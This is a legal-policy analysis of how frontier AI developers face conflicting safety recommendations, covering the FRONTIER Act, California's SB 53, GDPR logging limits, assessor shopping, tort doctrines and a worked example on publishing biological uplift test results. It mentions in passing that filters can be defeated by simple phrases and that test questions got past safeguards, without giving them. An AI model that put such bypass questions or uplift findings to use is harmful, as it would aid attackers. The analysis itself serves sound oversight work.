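Governments also use standards to help their own industries. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese security standard called WAPI instead of the one in ordinary Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to get the technology. China suspended the rule in 2004 after American objections, and ISO's members voted against adopting WAPI in 2006. Manufacturers later sold phones in China that supported both standards, so the conflict added to their costs but didn't keep their products off the market.

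National interest can make it impossible for a frontier model developer to follow all the rules and advice that apply to it. According to CSIS, the export order that barred foreigners from using Fable in June 2026 also covered Mythos. While such an order is in force, a developer cannot follow advice to let foreign experts test the model before release, unless the US government makes an exception. Without an exception, the developer can avoid this conflict only by not releasing the model where that advice applies.

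### Pairs of passages that pull apart

Four pairs of passages on frontier AI and related standards seem to conflict. All four can probably be reconciled, although two could become contradictions in particular circumstances. Two of the four pairs come from a single bill, the July text of the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, so some of the tension is between two good aims rather than two organisations.

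Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's public report on a new model must cover its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of each such assessment", but the same section allows the developer to remove information to "protect public safety". If a test finds that a model can guide a novice through seven of the ten steps in making a toxin, the developer can publish the score and the safeguards it has added while withholding the names of the steps. CSIS found that the laws and voluntary frameworks it compared also tend to require publication of safety plans, "often in redacted form".

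The permission to redact limits the duty to publish, so the two do not contradict each other. The limit is harder to apply when the result is itself dangerous, for example when one simple phrase defeats a filter. The developer could then reveal that it had found a weakness but not what the weakness was. The bill requires the developer to justify the redaction and send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the government could still check the result.

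The Joint Research Centre suggests that standards should specify the minimum an AI system's logs must contain, including times, software versions, and "user actions and decisions", but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing it. Logs matter for catastrophic risk because someone might ask for weapon instructions in small pieces over several months, and a developer could notice this only by comparing old conversations.

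A developer can follow both passages at some extra cost. It could replace names with codes, delete most conversations after 30 days, and keep only suspicious ones longer. If its filter flags one conversation in 1,000, it would keep 10,000 of every 10 million beyond 30 days. The word "necessary" still leaves room for dispute, since a safety team will want a longer record than a privacy regulator would.

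The conflict becomes strict if one authority requires the developer to keep data that another requires it to delete. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. It makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, but lawyers could dispute whether a foreign lawsuit qualifies.

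The FRONTIER Act's requirement to keep evidence can conflict with its protection of trade secrets. The Act requires an independent verification organisation (IVO) to keep its full report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years. It also lets the developer impose "reasonable security protocols" on the IVO to protect trade secrets. If a developer let the IVO read its weapons tests but not copy them, the IVO could not follow that protocol and also keep its evidence.

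The bill probably does not allow such a strict protocol. It expressly lets developers stop ordinary compliance auditors from copying or keeping documents, but it does not say the same for IVOs, and restrictions on IVOs must be "narrowly tailored". The developer and the IVO could also store the IVO's copies in a locked archive on the developer's premises. Adding a sentence to confirm that security protocols cannot override the duty to keep records would remove the problem.

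The European draft on risk management tells companies to consider the "state of the art", which a note describes as what is "generally accepted as good practice", not necessarily including research still at an experimental stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must lose its licence if new technology "renders the IVO's methods obsolete". A test could be both generally accepted and obsolete, because AI changes faster than a committee can agree on new tests.

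A company could resolve the conflict between standards by running both the accepted test and a newer one, but it would have to pay for both. The conflict would be more serious if the tests gave opposite results, because the company would then have to decide which to trust. The European draft would apply only where a frontier model is part of a high-risk system.

### Competing methods under the FRONTIER Act

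The FRONTIER Act could lead to more disagreements of this last kind, because each IVO would use the methods in its own licensing plan and developers would choose which IVO to hire. Each plan would need the Under Secretary's approval, but two plans with different methods can both be adequate.

Suppose one IVO asks novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks with a model's help, and finds that they do no better than novices with only the internet. Another IVO gives the same model a written virology exam, and it outscores most experts. Even if both IVOs use their licensed methods correctly, the first might consider the developer's present safeguards enough, while the second might recommend restricting access to approved laboratories.

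A developer with one IVO would not immediately face a contradiction, because it would receive only one set of recommendations. It could face one later if it changed IVO, or if the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" the first. The second IVO might tell it to remove a safeguard that the first had demanded, such as full logging, because the logs created too great a risk of theft. The public would also find it hard to compare developers, because a filter that blocks 95 per cent of attacks in one IVO's test is not necessarily better than one that blocks 90 per cent in another's.

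Differences between IVOs' methods are more dangerous when developers can choose their IVO. Suppose a model is slightly too risky, and each of five IVOs independently has a 70 per cent chance of noticing the problem. If the government assigned one at random, the model would have a 30 per cent chance of passing. If the developer could find out in advance which IVOs would approve the model, it would need only one of the five to miss the problem, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

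The same variety helps the public when the government chooses the second assessor. If two IVOs each have a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent. If they tend to miss the same problems, the developer's benefit from shopping around and the public's benefit from a second opinion are both smaller.

There is a strong argument for allowing competing methods, because nobody yet knows the best way to measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and any flaw in a single official method would affect the assessment of every model. An IVO could also add a better method to its plan without waiting for a committee, which is an important advantage given that the first European standard took three years. King argues convincingly that new methods can replace old ones without a change in the statute, though this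 assumes that somebody can tell which methods are better.

The bill contains several ways to find out and to limit the differences:

- The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for all assessments, taking existing good practice into account.
- Panels of experts can advise on granting and revoking licences.
- Each report must describe the methods used, and the developer must publish a redacted version.
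- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

IVOs may also become more alike even if no one requires it. The bill lets them subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so several might hire the same laboratory to test for biological weapons risks. That would make their results easier to compare but would remove much of the protection that different methods provide.

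The best arrangement would probably be a small set of common tests for every very large developer, with IVOs free to add their own. King suggests CAISI could supply shared methods without becoming a regulator, and the Under Secretary could make some of them compulsory through the minimum requirements. The Under Secretary should also choose the IVO for repeat assessments. The bill allows the Under Secretary to order a repeat from "a licensed IVO", but it is unclear whether this can be one the developer has not hired.

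## How the law treats a developer who faces contradictory recommendations

A developer that gets contradictory advice cannot follow all of it. If its model later contributes to a disaster, the victims will show the court the advice it did not follow, and the developer will show the advice it did. American courts treat both as evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care, but usually neither decides the case.

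### What following a recommendation proves

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning in time for the tugs to take shelter, but their radios belonged to the captains and were out of order. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what nearly everyone did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit still held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote a cost-benefit formula for negligence, reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Because some companies had thought radios necessary, he wrote, the court could say that they were right and the others "too slack".

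Courts treat the standards of private bodies and the recommendations of government agencies as a kind of custom. Following NIST's advice therefore helps a developer persuade a jury that it was careful, and ignoring the advice helps a victim persuade the jury that the developer was careless.

A company that breaks a binding safety regulation without a good excuse is usually negligent for that reason alone, but obeying the regulation is only some evidence that the company was careful. The usual explanation is that most regulations set a minimum. Geistfeld (2014) discusses an 1892 railway-crossing case in which the Supreme Court held that legislators could not decide in advance what prudence would require at every crossing. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute proposed a stronger defence for companies that comply, because regulators have more expertise than juries and see more than one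 accident. Geistfeld replies that a court can defer completely to a regulator and still find a compliant company negligent if the regulator set only a minimum and did not decide whether a careful company should do more.

By that reasoning, obeying a disclosure law is only weak evidence that a developer took care, because the law leaves most safety decisions to the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of those other duties.

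The value of this evidence can depend on the state and the type of claim. Wittlin reports in *Evidence of Compliance* that Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in late 2023 that a manufacturer in a product liability case may not show that it complied with safety standards. Most states still let the jury hear such evidence.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

European law gives more weight to standards cited in the Official Journal, such as EN 18286, because regulators must presume that a company following one meets the matching legal requirements. This settles many conflicts, since the company can then usually ignore an ISO standard that differs when dealing with the regulator. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models does not create the same presumption.

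The presumption does not protect a company from claims by people its product has harmed. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement. Meeting the requirements is not a general defence, so the directive is lopsided in much the same way as American law.

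A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Under a law Ohio adopted in 2018, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to one of several recognised frameworks, including NIST's and ISO's. Texas's AI law of 2025 offers a similar defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework. In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits over the use of their models by professionals, such as doctors, if the developers published technical details.

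Safe harbours give companies certainty and a reason to follow good advice, but they also remove the reason to do anything more. Suppose the listed framework omits a $5 million safeguard that would prevent $10 million of expected loss. Under negligence law, the developer would be expected to install it, but a developer inside the safe harbour could skip it and save the $5 million.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* opposes safe harbours, arguing that complying with federal rules should create neither immunity nor a presumption against liability under other laws. The July US House text of the FRONTIER Act gives immunity to independent verification organisations (IVOs) but not to developers. It does not specify what an IVO's approval proves in court, so the ordinary rule would probably apply and the approval would be some evidence of care.

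### Two schools of thought

Doctors often face divided advice, and the law gives them more protection than it gave the tug owner. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a case about a surgeon's use of a tourniquet, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that when competent medical authority is divided, a doctor is not liable for choosing a treatment that "a considerable number of recognized and respected" professionals support. According to *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998), the rule is meant to spare juries, who know little medicine, from choosing between two acceptable treatments. The doctor has to prove that the treatment has this support, though expert testimony can be enough without published literature.

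Expert bodies disagree about breast cancer screening, for example. In April 2026, the American College of Physicians' *New guidance from ACP says all average-risk females aged 50-74 should undergo* recommended a mammogram every two years from 50 to 74, and a discussion with a doctor for women in their forties. NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* notes that two years earlier, a federal task force had moved the starting age to 40. Two radiology societies urge yearly screening from 40, according to The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines*.

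| Source of advice | Screening for women at average risk | Mammograms from age 40 to 74 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology societies | Every year from 40 | 35 |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | Every two years from 40 | 18 |
| American College of Physicians | Every two years from 50 | 13, plus any that a woman chooses in her forties |

Suppose a doctor discusses screening with a woman of 42, she decides to wait, and at 46 she learns that she has advanced cancer. In Pennsylvania, the doctor could cite the American College of Physicians in defense. The patient's lawyer would reply that, as The ASCO Post reported, nearly every other national society disagrees. The court would then have to decide whether the doctor's side had a considerable number of supporters.

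This rule and the tug case lead to opposite results when practice is split. Hand held tug owners to the practice of the more careful companies, while the medical rule protects doctors who follow either practice. This is probably because a radio was cheap and had almost no drawbacks. More mammograms find some cancers earlier, but they also cause false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so the advice that looks strictest is not clearly the safest. Even doctors can be held liable when caution has no such drawback. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people that young.

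A court could make the same distinction for AI. If the stricter advice would only cost the developer money, as a second round of filter tests would, Hand's approach is better. If either course could kill people, there is a reasonable case for protecting a developer that chose between them in good faith.

But AI development lacks two features of medicine. The woman of 42 took part in the decision about her own risk, while the people a model might harm had no say. Medicine also has many thousands of practitioners, most of whom don't work for competing organizations. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and if five of them agreed on a cheap test, that would not amount to a respected school of thought.

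### Adequate and widely followed voluntary standards

The Consumer Product Safety Act deals with a regulator's choice rather than a company's. Since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Commission has had to rely on a voluntary standard, instead of writing its own, if following the voluntary standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely.

The 1981 committee report explained that compliance should generally mean the share of products that comply, not the share of manufacturers. If five of six AI developers followed a standard but the sixth had half of all users, 83 per cent of developers would comply, but only half of users would have a product that did.

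The blind cord rule that a court struck down in 2023 shows how the test works. The commission judged that the industry's 2018 standard dealt adequately with ready-made blinds, so it limited its new rule on operating cords to custom-made blinds, for which the standard still allowed dangerous cords.

When two standards conflict, this test favours the one that works and that companies follow. If neither is adequate, the regulator writes a rule. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "widely-accepted" covers only how many people accept a practice, so a popular but useless practice could qualify. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could correct this by considering adequacy when setting minimum requirements. Someone would still have to measure adequacy, which is much harder for a weapons test than for a window-blind cord.

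The consumer law does not make following the chosen standard a defence. Even a company that follows a binding commission rule can be liable to injured people under state law.

### When two duties cannot both be met

A company sometimes argues that federal law prevented it from doing what state law required. If the company is right, federal law overrides the state duty. Lawyers call this defence impossibility. Three Supreme Court cases about medicines define its limits.

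*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a musician who lost her forearm after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. A Vermont jury found the drug's warning too weak. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it had to use the label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change. To win on this argument, Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning.

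*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) concerned makers of generic drugs, who had to use the same label as the original brand. They could ask the FDA for a stronger warning but could not add one themselves. The Court barred the patients' claims because it considered only what the companies could do independently.

In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a woman had suffered terrible burns in a reaction to a generic painkiller. A lower court reasoned that the maker could obey both state and federal law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a company can always stop selling, so impossibility would never be a defence.

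If a state demanded a change to a model and federal law forbade that change, the developer could rely on *Bartlett* and would not have to withdraw the model to escape the conflict. But it would first have to show, as Wyeth could not, that federal law prevented it from obeying the state.

Impossibility preemption does not apply to two contradictory recommendations, because a developer can lawfully ignore either. It also does not apply when American and European laws conflict, because the rule that federal law prevails applies only to conflicts with state law.

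### Federal preemption and equivalent federal rules

Congress can also displace state law expressly, even when a company could obey both state and federal law. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would displace state duties on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, but it refers to "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A court would more likely read "new" as "in addition to federal law", because the bill also bars states from enforcing such duties and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53 as a target.

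Read literally, the clause would not cover a ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, because such a ban is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident. It would block California's modest disclosure law but leave the state free to revive SB 1047's release ban. A developer would object that a state ban undermined the federal scheme, and might win, but the wording of the clause would not settle the dispute. States could also set conditions for the AI systems they buy, so California could refuse to buy from a developer that kept its biological tests secret, even if it could not order the developer to publish them.

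Although the bill preserves general laws such as negligence, a developer might still argue that a verdict faulting it for keeping a test result secret is a state "requirement". The Supreme Court treated verdicts about medical devices that way in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The exception for general laws is a good answer to this argument, but the bill would be clearer if it mentioned injury claims. ARI wants Congress to preserve those claims expressly. The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan announced in November reportedly no longer overrides stronger state laws.

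Preemption would not settle a conflict between recommendations, because it removes legal duties and recommendations do not impose any. If the FRONTIER Act displaced SB 53, advice from NIST, ISO and the Frontier Model Forum would still conflict, and a jury could still hear all of it in a negligence case. Preemption would matter only if a state law had made one of the recommendations binding.

SB 53 has the same arrangement for incident reports as New York's law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal document that is equivalent or stricter, and a developer may then follow it instead of the state's reporting rules. The developer must still publish its framework and test summaries.

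The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify if it passed without preemption, because its reporting rules are stricter and its definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's. Both laws exclude lost share value, though SB 53 does so in a separate section. But a developer should consider the shorter federal deadline before choosing the federal route. A report filed five days after discovering an incident would meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. If the developer had declared that it would follow the federal 72-hour rule, the same report would be late, and SB 53 treats that failure as a violation of California law.

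SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### Ranking the sources

A law could settle conflicts by ranking the bodies that issue recommendations. American accountants did this in 1992 with an auditing standard that sorted the sources of accounting rules into four levels. If two sources conflicted, auditors were to prefer the one at the higher level. In 2009 a single authoritative code replaced the four levels.

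SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mention national, international and industry practice without ranking them. A ranking would make a developer's duty easy to predict, but any fixed order would sometimes give a bad answer. If international standards came first, a general ISO document on risk management could override a detailed government warning about one kind of biological test. Courts interpreting statutes often prefer a specific law to a general one, and a newer law to an older one. Those preferences would suit AI safety recommendations better than a ranking by the issuer's prestige, but they can conflict with each other, for example when the specific document is from 2024 and the general one is from 2026.

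The accountants also had the advantage that one private board wrote most of the important rules and could put them in order. No body has that role for frontier models. The Under Secretary could take it on by specifying in the framework requirements which advice prevails on each subject.

### Recording reasons for a departure

Under another approach, the developer may choose which recommendation to follow but must explain its choice. Britain has used this approach, called "comply or explain", for company boards since the Cadbury report of 1992. A listed company must follow the governance code or explain why it has not, and shareholders judge the explanation.

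SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, and it requires any developer that redacts information from a required document to describe and justify the redaction. The law does not require a developer to explain why it rejected a recommendation.

A written reason would also help in court. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) excuses a person who breaks a safety statute if obeying it would have put people in greater physical danger. A court should be no harsher on a developer that departed from mere advice for the same reason. A note written before the accident is much better evidence than a lawyer's explanation afterwards, but a note that mentions only cost would help the victims.

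The weakness of this approach is that companies can give empty explanations. British companies have often used stock phrases, and shareholders have seldom complained when the company was profitable. For AI, someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the company, such as an IVO, would have to read the explanations.

### Publishing or withholding a biological test

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices grow a dangerous virus, and finds that it raises their success rate from 10 to 40 per cent. The full results include the questions that got past the model's filters. The developer receives two recommendations and cannot follow both. A standards institute recommends publishing complete results so that others can check them, while a government security agency recommends publishing nothing, because attackers can learn from a high score which model to use.

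It could also publish the score and a description of its safeguards, but not the questions. The table gives invented estimates of each option's yearly effect, compared with publishing nothing.

| Option | Expected deaths prevented by outside scrutiny | Expected deaths added by helping attackers | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | None |
| Publish the score and safeguards | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 fewer deaths |
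| Publish everything | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 more deaths |

Partial publication is the best choice on these figures, although neither body recommended it. At $13.7 million a death, it is worth about $5.5 million a year more than secrecy and $11 million more than full publication. The legal answers lead to different results:

| Legal answer | Result for the developer |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence | Partial publication is reasonable. The advice of both bodies is only evidence. |
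| EU-style presumption | If regulators had cited only the institute's standard, publishing everything would satisfy them. |
| Safe harbour | If the law listed both bodies, either extreme would protect the developer. Partial publication might not. |
| Two schools of thought | As for a safe harbour, if enough respected experts supported each side. |
| Voluntary standard | The regulator would find neither recommendation adequate and could require partial publication. |
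| Impossibility | No defence, because neither recommendation is binding. |
| Preemption | No effect on the two recommendations. |
| Ranking | If government advice came first, the developer would publish nothing. |
| Recorded reasons | The developer could publish the score and explain why it withheld the questions. |

Safe harbours and the two-schools rule protect the developer best here when it follows one of two worse options. The two-schools rule comes from medicine and assumes that a treatment with many supporters is acceptable. That assumption is less likely to hold when each body considered only one side of the danger, as the institute and the agency did.

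Ordinary negligence handles the choice best in principle, but harm from publishing would be easier to prove than harm from secrecy. If an attacker used the published questions, investigators might find them on the attacker's computer. If the developer published nothing, victims would have to prove that some outside researcher would have read the score, spotted the weakness and got it fixed in time, and they would almost always fail. A developer worried about lawsuits would therefore lean towards secrecy, even where secrecy led to deaths.

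The disclosure laws, by contrast, favor publication. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its test results, and permits redactions only if they are "necessary" for public safety or another listed reason. On these figures, hiding the questions is necessary but hiding the score is not, because publishing the score prevents more deaths than it causes. The developer therefore could not fully follow the security agency's advice. It would not have to publish the questions, though, since the law requires only a summary.

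The FRONTIER Act would lead to much the same result, except that the Under Secretary would also receive the redacted questions. Under SB 53 the developer only has to keep them for five years.

The answer could change if the security agency had tested the model under a contract that forbade publication. SB 53 would then not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicted with the contract, and California could not require publication of the score. A developer could exploit this by agreeing to broad secrecy terms that the agency did not need.

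### Whether a free choice favours the weakest advice

If a developer can choose which recommendation to follow, it may choose the cheapest. Suppose four bodies recommend testing a filter against skilled attackers for 2, 10, 20 and 40 days, and the law accepts any of them. The developer then needs to test for only two days. A fifth body could lower that minimum but never raise it, so the more bodies the law recognises, the weaker the duty can become. An industry group could write the weakest recommendation.

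ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. A company willing to do that would probably also follow whichever outside recommendations suited it best.

The objection is strong against disclosure laws such as SB 53, which a developer can satisfy by honestly describing the two-day test and following it. It also applies to safe harbours that list several frameworks, though a legislature can reduce the problem by choosing the frameworks carefully, as Ohio's did.

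Following one of the contradictory recommendations is a much weaker defense in negligence cases. The tug owner followed the cheapest common practice and lost. A jury could also hear about the 20-day test, and if skilled attackers usually need two weeks to beat a filter, a developer that stopped testing after two days would have trouble defending itself. Under the two-schools rule, the developer would have to prove that many respected experts supported the short test. Under the consumer product test, two days of testing would be inadequate however many companies did the same. A duty to give reasons would be a weaker check, because a developer could satisfy it by writing "we consider two days sufficient" unless a reviewer had the power to reject the explanation.

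Requiring every developer to follow the strictest recommendation would stop them from picking whichever one suits them, and it might work well for deciding how long to test a filter. But the 40-day test could be expensive and find almost nothing that the 20-day test missed. The rule would also fail in the publication example, because both bodies could call their own advice the strict one.
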